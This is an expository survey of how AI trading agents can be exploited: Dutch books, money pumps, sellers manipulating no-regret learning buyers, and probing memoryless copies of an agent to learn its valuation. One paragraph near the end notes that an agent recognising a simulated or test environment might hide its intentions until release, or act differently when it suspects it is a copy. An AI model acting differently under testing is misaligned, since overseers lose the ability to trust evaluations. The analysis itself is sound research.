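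For an event and its negation, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives the arbitrage profit as |q(E) + q(not E) − 1| / 2. When a contradiction involves more events, the exploiter has to spread the bet over more tickets. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a language model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 that a stock's return would fall in two neighbouring ranges, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either one. The mismatch is 0.0334, but the exploiter needs a third of a ticket on each of three events, so the arbitrage profit is 0.0111.

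The arbitrage profit depends on which events an exploiter asks about. Adding events can raise it but never lower it, so a low figure on a short list is weak evidence that an agent is coherent. The arbitrage profit is also a rate, so the loss in dollars depends on how much the agent bets. An agent with an arbitrage profit of 0.001 that accepts bets with a total face value of $1 million can lose $1,000, while one with an arbitrage profit of 0.2 that accepts a total of only $10 in face value can lose only $2.

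### Inconsistent updating

An agent can also contradict itself over time. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculated how much of its wealth such an agent can lose for certain.

Suppose that on Thursday an agent with $110 has a quotient of 0.6 on a storm on Saturday. On Friday it will see a weather forecast, which it thinks is equally likely to be bad or good. After a bad forecast it will have a quotient of 0.7, and after a good one 0.3. It therefore expects its Friday quotient to average 0.5, although its quotient on Thursday is 0.6. A bookmaker can make three trades at the agent's own prices:

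1. On Thursday it sells the agent a ticket that pays $100 if the storm comes, for $60.
2. Also on Thursday, it buys a contract from the agent for $50. On Friday, the agent must pay whatever it then thinks a $100 storm ticket is worth, which will be $70 or $30.
3. On Friday it buys a $100 storm ticket from the agent for that same amount.

The agent has $100 after Thursday's trades. On Friday it pays $70 or $30 on the contract and receives the same sum for the ticket. On Saturday the ticket it bought and the ticket it sold cancel out. It finishes with $100 whatever the forecast and the weather turn out to be, so it has lost one eleventh of the money it started with.

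No set of trades could take a larger share for certain, given one rule. The agent must always have enough money to cover the most it could owe on the contracts it has sold, without counting those it holds. On Friday it could owe $100 and has exactly $100, so the bookmaker can't use a larger ticket. Reason and colleagues prove that the largest sure loss, as a share of initial wealth, is

D / (1 + D),

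where D is the total variation distance between the agent's current prediction and the average of its expected future ones. This distance is the largest gap between the two in the probability of any event. Here D is 0.1, and 0.1/1.1 is one eleventh.

D can't exceed one, so the bookmaker can take at most half the agent's wealth this way before the agent updates again. Losses can still accumulate. If the same inconsistency appeared in eight separate forecasts and a bookmaker fully exploited each one, the agent would have less than half its money left.

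### Can the agent avoid the loss?

An agent that refuses every bet is safe, but it gives up the good bets too, and an agent sent out to trade has to accept something. Some agents can't refuse at all. The Stanford entry considers a contest in which an agent must announce its betting quotients, and its opponent then chooses the stakes and the side of each bet. An opponent who wants to win as much as possible can bankrupt an agent whose quotients are incoherent.

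A more selective agent could judge each bet together with those it already holds. After buying the first storm ticket for 60 cents, it would pay no more than 40 cents for the second. The Dutch book argument rules this out by assuming that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth separately. Hájek calls this assumption the package principle and gives a reason to doubt it. If neither of two prizes would pay for a bus ticket but both together would, the pair is worth more than the sum of the prizes' separate values. An agent that prices whole packages can value the storm tickets separately at 60 and 50 cents and still avoid a sure loss, but only if it keeps track of its earlier bets.

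The same contradiction can also make the agent money. If the storm bettor sold both tickets instead of buying them, it would collect $1.10 and pay out $1. Hájek calls a set of bets that guarantees the agent a gain a "Czech Book". It seems to give agents as much reason to be incoherent as a Dutch book gives them to be coherent, but an exploiter chooses the profitable side, so the agent gains only if the other party is generous or makes a mistake. Hájek also notes that the symmetry disappears if agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent agent with quotients of 0.6 and 0.4 would then sell both tickets for $1.10 too, and could take any other sure gain it was offered without being exposed to sure losses.

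The bookmaker also has to find the contradiction. Hájek points out that a bookmaker who knows nothing about the agent's prices could inflict a sure loss by accident, but a business can't rely on such accidents. Even a bookmaker with a full list of quotients may have trouble. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a whole set of logically related claims for coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Checking for contradictions among a small, fixed number of claims is much easier. A thousand claims contain about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, and a computer can check them all. A bookmaker is therefore likely to find a mismatch like the storm bettor's, while nobody may find one that involves hundreds of claims at once. If a contradiction is easy to find, rival traders may find it too and compete the profit away.

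### Incomplete preferences

The last objection is that an agent can fail to maximise expected utility and still never lose money in these ways. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that writers on AI safety have often claimed otherwise, citing "coherence theorems" that don't exist. He rejects the claim that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than some available alternative in one respect and better in none. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, but their theorem isn't about dominated strategies or exploitation. The Dutch book theorem is about sure losses, but it constrains only betting quotients, not preferences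 in general.

Thornley's main example is completeness, the requirement that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with an apple may have no preference between it and an orange. If it is indifferent, it will prefer the orange to the apple less 10 cents. If it instead has a preferential gap, it may have no preference between these two either. It might then swap the apple for the orange, and the orange for the apple less 10 cents, and end up with the same apple and 10 cents less.

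However, the agent's preferences do not force it to make these swaps. Gustafsson agrees that this is an implausible way to exploit anyone, because the agent might stop at the orange and leave the exploiter with no profit. To avoid the loss, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent turned down earlier. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the apple will not accept the apple less 10 cents. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can plan ahead for the offers it will receive, the policy never makes it act against a preference.

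Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved that an agent with preferential gaps need never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about future events. To avoid both, the agent rules out any acceptable plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. The result matters to Thornley because he wants to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that will let people shut them down. John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that such gaps would lead an agent into dominated strategies.

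Gustafsson has a money pump that forces an agent with incomplete preferences to pay. The exploiter first offers to let the agent keep its apple for 10 cents. If the agent refuses, later offers could lead it to pay 20 cents for the apple, since it doesn't consider that worse than the orange it could have instead. A cautious agent pays the 10 cents to rule this out. The argument assumes that only the options still available should affect a choice. An agent with Thornley's policy rejects that assumption. It knows that if it turns down the apple for 10 cents, it will remember doing so and refuse to pay 20 cents later, so it has no reason to pay now.

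Philosophers can dispute whether it is rational to let past options influence a present choice, but a designer could still build an AI agent to follow the policy, provided the agent keeps a record of what it has refused. The policy would even protect the academic with the three contracts. Having refused B, the academic would also refuse C and keep A without paying anything. But the academic prefers C to A, so the policy avoids the loss here only by overriding a preference.

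## What does coherence protect an agent against, and what does it not?

A single inequality covers both the seller who knows a buyer's valuation and the bookmaker who finds a contradiction. Suppose an agent's preferences fit a utility function u measured in dollars, so that u(x) is what its holdings x, not counting cash, are worth to it. The agent accepts a trade only if the trade raises u by at least as much as the agent has to pay. If it starts with x₀, holds x₁ after the first trade and so on, and pays pₜ in trade t, then every trade it accepts satisfies

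pₜ ≤ u(xₜ) − u(xₜ₋₁).

Now add up n such trades. On the right-hand side, the value of each intermediate set of holdings appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the last and the first remain:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ u(xₙ) − u(x₀).

A coherent agent's payments therefore can't add up to more than the value it has gained. The seller who charges $100, $80 and $60 for three units reaches this limit, since the buyer pays $240 for units worth $240 to it. Changing the order of the offers or breaking them into smaller steps would not get the seller any more, because the limit depends only on what the buyer holds before and after the trades.

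A money pump violates the inequality. The academic with the three contracts paid $3 but finished with the original contract, which makes the right-hand side zero for every possible u, so no utility function of this kind fits those choices. An exploiter gains nothing by taking a coherent agent through a series of trades that returns it to where it started.

The proof assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the agent however much cash it has. An agent that values money more as it runs short has a similar protection. If no trade it accepts makes it worse off, it can't end up worse off than it started, so a series of trades that leaves it with its original goods can't leave it with less money. If it ends up with different goods, it has paid no more in total than it would have agreed to pay at the start to swap directly for them.

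However, coherence gives this protection only if the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. Suppose a traveller needs cash after a burglary and sells her phone to a dealer for $100. If she would pay $1,000 to have it back a week later, the dealer can sell it back to her and make $900, in effect lending her $100 for a week at an enormous rate of interest. Her preferences are still coherent once we take the date into account, because cash was worth far more to her on the night of the burglary.

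### Incoherence in a record of purchases

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) show in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* that a record of purchases contains no money pump if and only if some utility function measured in dollars explains every purchase in it.

Suppose a shopper buys one apple and two pears in a week when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper buys two apples and one pear. It spends $5 each week, although the basket it bought in the other week would have cost only $4. An arbitrageur who knows these plans can sell the shopper its chosen basket for $5 each week and buy the other basket in the market for $4. After two weeks the arbitrageur has the same stock of fruit as before and $2 more.

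The shopper wasted $2 even if it strongly prefers one of the baskets, because it could have had the same two baskets in the opposite order for $2 less. Lanier and colleagues prove that, in general, the most an arbitrageur can pump out of a shopper's record equals the least value the shopper can have wasted, judged by the utility function most favorable to its choices.

The shopper's tastes may be consistent. Each of its baskets would make sense at the other week's prices, so it may be working from an out-of-date price list. A purchasing program with coherent preferences and stale data can therefore be open to a money pump.

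### Comparing the two losses

Suppose a shopping agent has $1,000. It will pay up to $100 for an item that costs the seller $40. It also has cyclic preferences among three phone plans and will pay $1 for each switch to a plan it prefers. An exploiter who sells it the item for $100 makes $60. Taking the agent once around the three plans makes only $3, but the exploiter can repeat the cycle, and after 21 cycles it has made $63, more than it made on the item.

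After buying the item, the agent has $900 left, enough for 300 cycles, so the exploiter can make $960 altogether unless the agent changes its behaviour. The exploiter would do better not to sell the item, because it could then take $999 in 333 cycles with the pump alone and avoid the $40 cost of supplying the item.

| | Known valuation | Contradictory prices or preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | At most the surplus, here $60 | Limited only by the agent's money and what it will accept |
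| Repeatability | Once for each new item the agent wants | Without limit, if each cycle restores the starting position |
| Knowledge needed | The agent's valuation of the item | The prices or preferences that conflict |
| Where the agent ends up | No worse off than without the trade | Worse off than without the trade |

The comparison changes if the agent wants a new item every week. Over a year, the agent pays $5,200 for 52 items worth $5,200 to it, and the seller takes $3,120 of surplus, which is more than the agent had to begin with. This is possible only because the agent's owner keeps supplying money and the seller keeps supplying things the owner wants. A pump might also end much sooner than calculated, since an owner is likely to notice hundreds of phone plan changes, while a purchase at the full valuation looks like any other purchase.

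Neither exploiter has to know much about the rest of the world. In *Dutch Books, Coherence and Logical Consistency*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani imagines a bookie who has only a "credence spreadsheet", which lists the claims an agent has an opinion on and how confident it is in each. If the agent is incoherent, the bookie can exploit it using only the spreadsheet. For pumps based on purchases, Lanier and colleagues show that an arbitrageur who knows only how often each set of prices and each basket occurs can eventually make as much per purchase as one who foresees them all.

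### Betting against someone who knows more

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a Dutch book with a loss that requires the bookie to know more about the facts than the agent does. Coherence does not protect an agent against the second kind of loss.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't, but the event's actual chance is 0.7. These credences are coherent. A bettor who knows the true chance buys $1 tickets on the event from the agent for 50 cents each. Each ticket has a 70% chance of paying out, so the agent loses an average of 20 cents per ticket. If the agent makes this mistake about 1,000 unrelated events and sells one ticket on each, it can expect to lose $200 and will almost certainly lose more than $150. The storm bettor's incoherence cost only 10 cents on each pair of tickets, so inaccurate credences can easily cost an agent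 more than incoherent ones.

The inequality still holds in this case, but u measures value by the agent's own beliefs. By those beliefs, the agent sold a ticket worth 50 cents for 50 cents.

Catonini and Lanzani (2022) study agents that receive evidence step by step and are offered a bet after each discovery. They distinguish an agent that loses money in every possible state of the world from one that loses on average in every state. Updating by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, protects an agent from a guaranteed loss, but the agent may still lose on average if it applies the rule to a wrong model of its evidence.

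### What an offer reveals

One defence is to ask why the other party wants the bet. *Shady Gambles* (2008) describes a person who has no evidence about a proposition and therefore has a credence of 0.5 in it. Someone offers a bet that pays $15 if the proposition is true and costs $10 if it is false. By the person's own credence, the bet is worth $2.50 on average. But a bookie who is trying to win money would offer such good terms only if the proposition was probably false, so the offer is a reason to lower the credence.

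Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove that this reasoning can rule out trade completely. In their model, traders have already made every mutually beneficial exchange, and then receive private information. The traders don't like risk for its own sake, and they agree about how to interpret each piece of information, though they may have started with different opinions. If it is common knowledge that everyone accepts some further trade (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), then no trader can expect to gain from it, and strictly risk-averse traders won't trade at all.

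The proof is by contradiction. Suppose everyone accepted such a trade and at least one trader expected to gain. Before receiving their information, the traders could have agreed to make that trade if these circumstances arose and to do nothing otherwise. The agreement would have made at least one of them better off and nobody worse off. But the theorem assumes that they had already made every such exchange.

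Milgrom and Stokey illustrate how much reasoning this takes with a $1 bet between two traders, here called Ann and Ben. Each trader has only partial information about which of five possible situations has arisen.

| Situation | How likely it is | Ann's chance of winning | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
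| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

In situation 3, Ann knows the situation is 3 or 4, and Ben knows it is 2 or 3. Each calculates that their own chance of winning is two-thirds. If they go by these figures, they both accept.

A slightly more careful Ann asks whether she can learn anything from Ben's acceptance. On his own figures, Ben would accept in both situation 3 and situation 4, so she concludes that she can't, and she still bets.

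Ann also has to consider how Ben will reason. She will certainly refuse in situation 5, where she has only a 20% chance of winning. So if Ben knows the situation is 4 or 5, he should expect her to accept only in 4, where he is likely to lose, and he should refuse too. Ann can then work out that if Ben accepts, it must be situation 3, where the bet is even. If she dislikes risk at all, she will refuse. Ben can reach the same conclusion by starting from the other end of the table.

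The agent with a credence of 0.5 can use the same idea to set its prices. Suppose it thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3, and that anyone who approaches it knows which. A request to buy a ticket then shows that the chance is 0.7, so the agent should ask for at least 70 cents, which leaves the bettor with nothing to gain. If it instead thinks that half the people who approach it know nothing and buy or sell at random, a request to buy should raise its estimate to 0.6. It should then sell at 60 cents and, by the same reasoning, buy at 40 cents.

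An agent that trades at 50 cents with anyone learns nothing from being asked to trade, so it lacks this defence. Using a single betting quotient for both sides of a bet makes sense when a psychologist wants to measure belief, but it is a bad way to bet against someone who wants to win.

Such an agent may still be coherent. If it believes that people's offers are unrelated to the truth, it has no reason to change its mind when it receives an offer. The belief is false, but the probability axioms don't forbid it.

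The no-trade theorem applies only when the sole motive for trading is to win a bet. A buyer who values headphones more than the shop does can gain from buying them even if the shop knows more about them.

Language models may have trouble with this kind of inference. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports simulated auctions in which the winner paid its own bid. The item was worth the same to every bidder, but each had only an estimate of its value. The highest bid tends to come from the bidder with the most inflated estimate, so winning is evidence of having overestimated. The winning models did not lower their bids enough to account for this, and their average profit was −2.54 with four bidders and −5.55 with seven. They lost money for much the same reason as the agent that ignores what an offer reveals, although nobody had designed offers to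 exploit them.

### Selling to a buyer that learns from experience

Some buyers have to commit before they know the price. An advertiser bidding for space on a search engine, for example, may not know what a given bid will win or cost. Many such buyers use an algorithm that tries different bids and favours those that have worked well. These algorithms are usually held to a standard called "no regret", which compares the algorithm's average payoff with what the best single bid would have earned on average against the same sequence of prices. Any shortfall must shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

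*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) proves that a seller can take nearly all the value from buyers that use mean-based algorithms, which almost never choose an option whose total past payoff is well below another's. Several standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including EXP3, which chooses at random but favours options with higher past payoffs.

Their main example has 1,200 rounds and an item that costs the seller nothing. In each round the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer with probability one half, 50 cents with probability one quarter, and $1 with probability one quarter. The buyer knows the current value and keeps a separate record of past payoffs for each of the three values. It can bid $1 and get the item, or bid nothing and get nothing. The seller charges nothing for a $1 bid in the first 600 rounds and $1 in the last 600.

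When the item is worth 50 cents, the buyer gains 50 cents a round in the first half. In the second half it loses 50 cents a round, but its record for bidding stays positive until the very end, so it goes on bidding. When the item is worth 25 cents, the record improves by 25 cents a round and then worsens by 75 cents a round. It reaches zero after 200 expensive rounds, and the buyer stops. The expected totals are:

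| Value of the item | Items received free | Items bought for $1 | Buyer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 300 | 100 | $0 |
| 50 cents | 150 | 150 | $0 |
| $1 | 150 | 150 | $150 |

The seller collects $400. If it had charged the same price in every round, it could have collected at most $300.

With more options, the seller can take most of the remaining value as well. It makes each option cheap at first and expensive later, and times the changes so that the buyer takes the item in every round but finishes with almost no net gain. If the item is worth $600 to the buyer in total, the seller can bring its revenue as close to $600 as it likes, given enough rounds.

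Braverman and colleagues show that one auction, with all its prices fixed in advance, works for every distribution of the buyer's values. The seller only has to know that the buyer's algorithm is mean-based, not the buyer's values or their probabilities. An owner who kept an agent's valuations secret could still lose nearly all the surplus if the seller knew how the agent learned.

In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) extend the result to any number of buyers whose values come from the same distribution. This is harder for the seller, who must now find out in each round which buyer values the item most. Their auction alternates between ordinary sales and huge surcharges, and they describe it as impractical.

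They also point out a limit on what any seller can take. A no-regret buyer could have bid nothing in every round, so its total payments can't exceed the total value it receives by much, and the average excess per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Coherence provides nearly the same limit, but the no-regret buyer's limit applies only to the total. The buyer still accepts many trades that a coherent buyer who could see the price would refuse, such as paying $1 for something worth 25 cents.

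*Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2025) analyses a buyer with one fixed valuation. The seller can try a series of prices on any no-regret buyer, infer its valuation from how often it buys, and then charge slightly less than that valuation for the remaining rounds. The buyer ends up with almost nothing, but it doesn't pay more than the item is worth to it. Other learning algorithms lack even this protection. Some explore for a while and then settle on one option for good, which works well if the seller's terms never change. But once such a buyer has settled on buying, the seller can raise the price to the maximum the market's rules allow, and the buyer keeps paying it. Its loss is then unrelated to its valuation, as with a money pump.

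### Learning algorithms that resist

In the 1,200-round example, the buyer lost more than it had to because it ignored some of its own experience. Its record in 25-cent rounds led it to stop bidding in them after round 800, but in 50-cent rounds it kept bidding to the end and lost what it had gained. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that also compares its results with what it would have earned by acting as if its value were lower. Against a buyer using this algorithm, the seller can do essentially no better than charge the best fixed price in every round.

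A simpler precaution is for the buyer never to bid more than the item is worth. The seller can then no longer tempt the buyer into paying $1 for a 25-cent item, but can still profit by starting with a high price and lowering it later. In the example, the seller would accept only bids of 50 cents or more for the first 400 rounds and then accept 25 cents as well. When the item is worth $1, the buyer has gained so much from bidding 50 cents in the early rounds that it keeps doing so, although 25 cents would now be enough. The seller collects $350, less than $400 but more than the $300 from a fixed price.

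Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes a more general safeguard called no swap regret. For each option, an algorithm of this kind checks whether a different option would have done better in the rounds where it chose that one. When it changes its choice, it starts collecting new evidence and relies less on an average from old conditions. In ordinary repeated games, an opponent can't do better against such an algorithm in the long run than by committing to one fixed strategy.

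This helps a buyer with a single fixed valuation less than it seems to. Okumura points out that a seller who knows that valuation can take the full surplus by committing to a price just below it, so an algorithm that limits the seller to this amount may still leave the buyer with nothing. Okumura's own algorithm protects the buyer more. It first tries every option on a schedule that doesn't depend on the buyer's valuation, records the terms it gets, and stops trading for good if the terms later change too much. In the long run, the buyer keeps at least what it would have kept if the seller had set the best single price without learning anything about the buyer.

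Random errors in the learner's calculations do not reliably protect it. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) shows that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent who knows how a noisy learner updates can often still exploit the learner.

### Is the learning buyer coherent?

Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer that pays $1 for something it values at 25 cents is obviously irrational only to someone who knows the seller's plan. The buyer has seen hundreds of free items followed by some expensive ones, and it cannot know whether the high prices will last.

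At least one version of this buyer is fully coherent. Suppose it believes that the seller draws each round's price from the same unknown distribution, and it uses Bayes' rule to learn that distribution. After 600 free items and 100 at $1, it expects the next one to cost about 14 cents, so a bid looks worthwhile even when the item is worth only 25 cents. This buyer has one utility function and consistent probabilities, and by its own estimate it gains from every bid.

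The method is close to fictitious play, a classic learning rule in game theory. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that fictitious play is essentially the best response of a Bayesian with a particular starting belief about the opponent. Its weakness, according to *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), is that it mistakenly assumes the opponent's strategy stays the same. If that assumption were true, relying on the past average would work very well. Hartline notes that choosing the option with the best record is optimal when payoffs come from one fixed distribution.

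EXP3 and similar algorithms are harder to classify. They choose partly at random and sometimes take an option that looks worse, so their choices may not all fit a single utility function and set of beliefs. Hartline calls the no-regret condition a relaxed notion of rationality because it is met by agents that always choose the best response, but also by many that sometimes choose something else.

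The coherent version of the buyer loses for the same reason as the agent that sold tickets at 50 cents. Its beliefs are consistent, but they leave out the possibility that the other party is choosing its offers with the buyer in mind. A buyer that gave this possibility some probability from the start could treat the free items as bait and stop bidding soon after the price rose. The buyer would also avoid the loss if it saw the price before committing, since no coherent buyer would then pay $1 for a 25-cent item.

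## What does querying copies of an agent reveal that live trading does not?

When a buyer trades with the same seller every week, its answers affect the prices it sees later, even if it sees each price before committing. A buyer that plans ahead will therefore sometimes refuse a price it would otherwise be glad to pay.

Suppose an agent wants one item a week for a year and values each at $100. Each item costs the seller $40. The seller starts at $90, keeps the price unchanged after a sale, and cuts it by $2 after a refusal. If the agent accepts every price below its valuation, it pays $90 each week and gains $520 over the year. If it refuses the first 23 offers, the price falls to $44, and the agent gains $56 in each of the remaining 29 weeks, or $1,624 in total. No other pattern of answers earns it more. The seller then makes $116, although it could have made $2,600 by charging $90 every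 week regardless of what the agent did.

### Learning from a patient buyer

In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) analysed this problem for websites that sell advertising space one page view at a time. Often only one advertiser bids, so the seller's revenue depends on the minimum price it sets. The seller would like to use the advertiser's past behaviour to learn what that price should be.

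In the model, a seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the same buyer in each of T rounds. The buyer's value for each item lies between 0 and 1. The seller uses an algorithm to set each price based on the earlier prices and the buyer's answers. It announces the algorithm in advance, and the buyer then chooses which offers to accept to maximize its total surplus.

The buyer may care less about later rounds. The surplus from round t has a weight γₜ, which is at most 1 and never increases, and the weights add up to

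Tᵧ = γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_T.

A buyer that cares equally about 200 rounds has a Tᵧ of 200. If it gives each round 80% of the weight of the one before, Tᵧ stays below 5 however many rounds there are.

Amin and colleagues compare the seller's revenue with what it would have earned if it had known the distribution of the buyer's values and charged the best fixed price to a buyer that accepted every price up to its value. They prove that, for any algorithm the seller uses, there is some buyer against which its revenue falls short of this benchmark by at least Tᵧ/12. If values go up to $100 and the buyer doesn't discount the future, the shortfall averages at least $8.33 a round, however many rounds they play.

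A buyer with a high valuation can always behave like one with a low valuation. If the seller's algorithm ends up selling to $50 buyers at $50, a $100 buyer can give the same answers and keep $50 on every item. The seller can prevent this only by giving up sales to the $50 buyers. Amin and colleagues show that the seller therefore does no better over the whole series of rounds than it would by repeating a single sale and ignoring earlier rounds.

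A seller that picks every price at random soon has a good estimate of the buyer's valuation, because the buyer's answers don't affect later prices and the buyer gains nothing by misleading the seller. But if the seller will later use those answers to set prices, the buyer has a reason to mislead it from the start, so the seller can get honest answers from a patient buyer only by promising not to act on them.

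### Impatient and naive buyers

The seller does much better if the buyer discounts the future. Suppose the agent in the weekly example counts each week's gain at 80% of the previous week's. Refusing the first offer would cost it $10 now and save it $2 each week after. Those savings are worth at most $8 to it today, so it buys at $90. Advertisers often discount steeply because, for example, an advertisement for a film is worth little long after the film's release.

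*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) gives algorithms whose total loss against a discounting buyer with a fixed valuation grows in proportion to log log T, where T is the number of rounds. Squaring the number of rounds, for example from a thousand to a million, therefore adds only a fixed amount to the loss. A main technique is to repeat a refused price for several rounds, so that a buyer pretending to have a low valuation must give up several purchases in a row. One of the algorithms also never lowers its price, so refusing can delay an increase but can't cause a cut.

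The seller can do even better by offering a menu of choices instead of a single price. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) shows that a two-entry menu in each round can keep the total loss proportional to Tᵧ. If the buyer has a fixed discount rate, the loss then stops growing with the number of rounds. Zuo also proves that no menu can make the loss grow more slowly than Tᵧ, so a buyer that doesn't discount still prevents the seller from using what it learns.

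These results assume that the seller can commit to its algorithm. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, study a seller that can't commit and doesn't know whether its buyer is planning ahead. "Naive" buyers accept any price up to their valuation, while "sophisticated" ones consider how their answer will affect the next price.

In one version there are two sales, supply is free, and valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100. A seller that charges $50 both times earns $50 on average. If it adjusts the second price to the buyer's first answer, it earns about $57 when all buyers are naive, but only $45 when all are sophisticated. Its revenue is lowest, at about $44, when roughly 63% are sophisticated. Having some naive buyers can hurt the seller because a refusal is more convincing when it might come from a naive buyer whose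 valuation really is low.

The seller's prospects improve when the sales continue indefinitely. Earlier theory predicted that a seller facing patient, sophisticated buyers might end up giving the item away. Patel and colleagues show that this outcome can't persist if some buyers are naive. They also find outcomes in which the seller does learn and earns at least a fixed fraction of what it could by committing to a price, even if naive buyers are very rare.

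A buyer who will meet the seller only once has no reason to hide what an item is worth to them, because their single bid comes too late to affect the seller's minimum price. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) contrasts eBay, where a typical buyer takes part in only a few auctions, with companies that buy advertising for others and bid against the same seller billions of times. These companies can gain by bidding less than an item is worth to them, because low bids lead the seller to set lower minimum prices.

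### Why a copy has no reason to hold back

A seller that queries memoryless copies gets the honest answers of a one-time buyer and can ask as many questions as it likes. Each copy faces no later prices, so it gains nothing by refusing a good offer. Amin and colleagues note that the incentive to mislead also disappears when a seller meets a new buyer in every round and sets prices using only previous buyers' answers. Copies are like a series of new buyers who all have the same valuation.

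The seller also no longer loses sales or surplus when it guesses wrong. Its only cost is that of running the copies.

The real buyer usually can't find out that this has happened. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that an agent acting in the real world generally can't access what its simulated counterpart saw. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) lists other things researchers can do to an AI agent but not to a person, such as erasing its memory and inspecting its source code.

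All this depends on the agent treating a test like a real sale. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* assumes that the agent either doesn't learn that it has been simulated or can't react to this. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) identifies a similar assumption behind safety testing, because an agent that could recognise a simulated environment might hide its intentions until after its release. An agent that suspects it is a copy has a reason to refuse good prices, since refusing could benefit the agent that makes the real purchase, and a designer could build it to refuse them.

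Researchers already question shopping agents in much this way. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as buyers. In each product category, the researchers showed a model eight competing products 200 times, shuffling their positions, and recorded what it bought. They then had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buyer, and ran the 200 trials again. All three buyers were available to paying customers, so a real seller could have run the same trials before listing its product.

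An agent's developer might forbid such tests but can also have good reasons to allow them. In an example from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000 of savings. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000, but the company could instruct it to steal the money. Without more information, she keeps her savings where they are. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first, there is an equilibrium in which the company is honest 93% of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. A developer that allows inspection for this reason also exposes its agent to sellers who want to know what it will pay.

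### Ten questions for one valuation

Suppose the seller knows only that the valuation of our $100 buyer is somewhere between $0 and $1,024. It can offer each copy a price in the middle of the remaining range, a method known as binary search:

| Question | Price offered | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $512 | no | $0 to $512 |
| 2 | $256 | no | $0 to $256 |
| 3 | $128 | no | $0 to $128 |
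| 4 | $64 | yes | $64 to $128 |
| 5 | $96 | yes | $96 to $128 |
| 6 | $112 | no | $96 to $112 |
| 7 | $104 | no | $96 to $104 |
| 8 | $100 | yes | $100 to $104 |
| 9 | $102 | no | $100 to $102 |
| 10 | $101 | no | $100 to $101 |

Ten questions are enough because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1. Another seven would locate the valuation to within a cent, and doubling the original range would add only one question.

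If the seller ran the same search in live weekly sales, it would lose seven sales worth $60 each and collect a total of $40 less than it could have on the other three, so the search would cost it $460 even if the buyer answered honestly. Drutsa names binary search as the best-known example of a pricing method that a strategic buyer can mislead.

A menu can reduce the ten questions to one. Zuo describes a menu for a buyer that thinks only about the current round, as a memoryless copy must. If valuations go up to $200, the seller can let the copy choose any probability a of getting the item, at a price of 100a² dollars. The $100 buyer expects to gain 100a − 100a², which is largest at a = 0.5. A $60 buyer would choose 0.3. The chosen probability is always the valuation divided by 200, so one choice reveals the valuation exactly. But the copy has to find the best point on a curve, and an agent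 that is good at accepting or refusing a price may be worse at this.

This effort is worthwhile for many purchases. The seller in the earlier example, who knew only that a valuation was between $90 and $110, could earn at most $50 on average. Knowing each buyer's exact valuation would raise that to $60, so the information is worth $10 a sale, far more than ten short questions to a language model would cost.

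Mapping a buyer's valuations can take many more questions when products interact. If the buyer's values for 20 products add up, ten questions per product are enough, or 200 in total. If the value of each product depends on which others the buyer already has, there are more than a million possible bundles, and each may need its own ten questions.

### A contradiction takes several answers

The seller can use a valuation as soon as it has found it, but finding a contradiction requires comparing several answers. Seven yes-or-no offers locate a betting quotient to the nearest cent, so 14 will show whether an agent's quotients on rain and no rain add up to one. If they do, the exploiter has nothing to bet on there and must look for a contradiction among other propositions. Filbry and colleagues test language models on small sets of propositions like this one, where the arithmetic is trivial once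 the answers are known.

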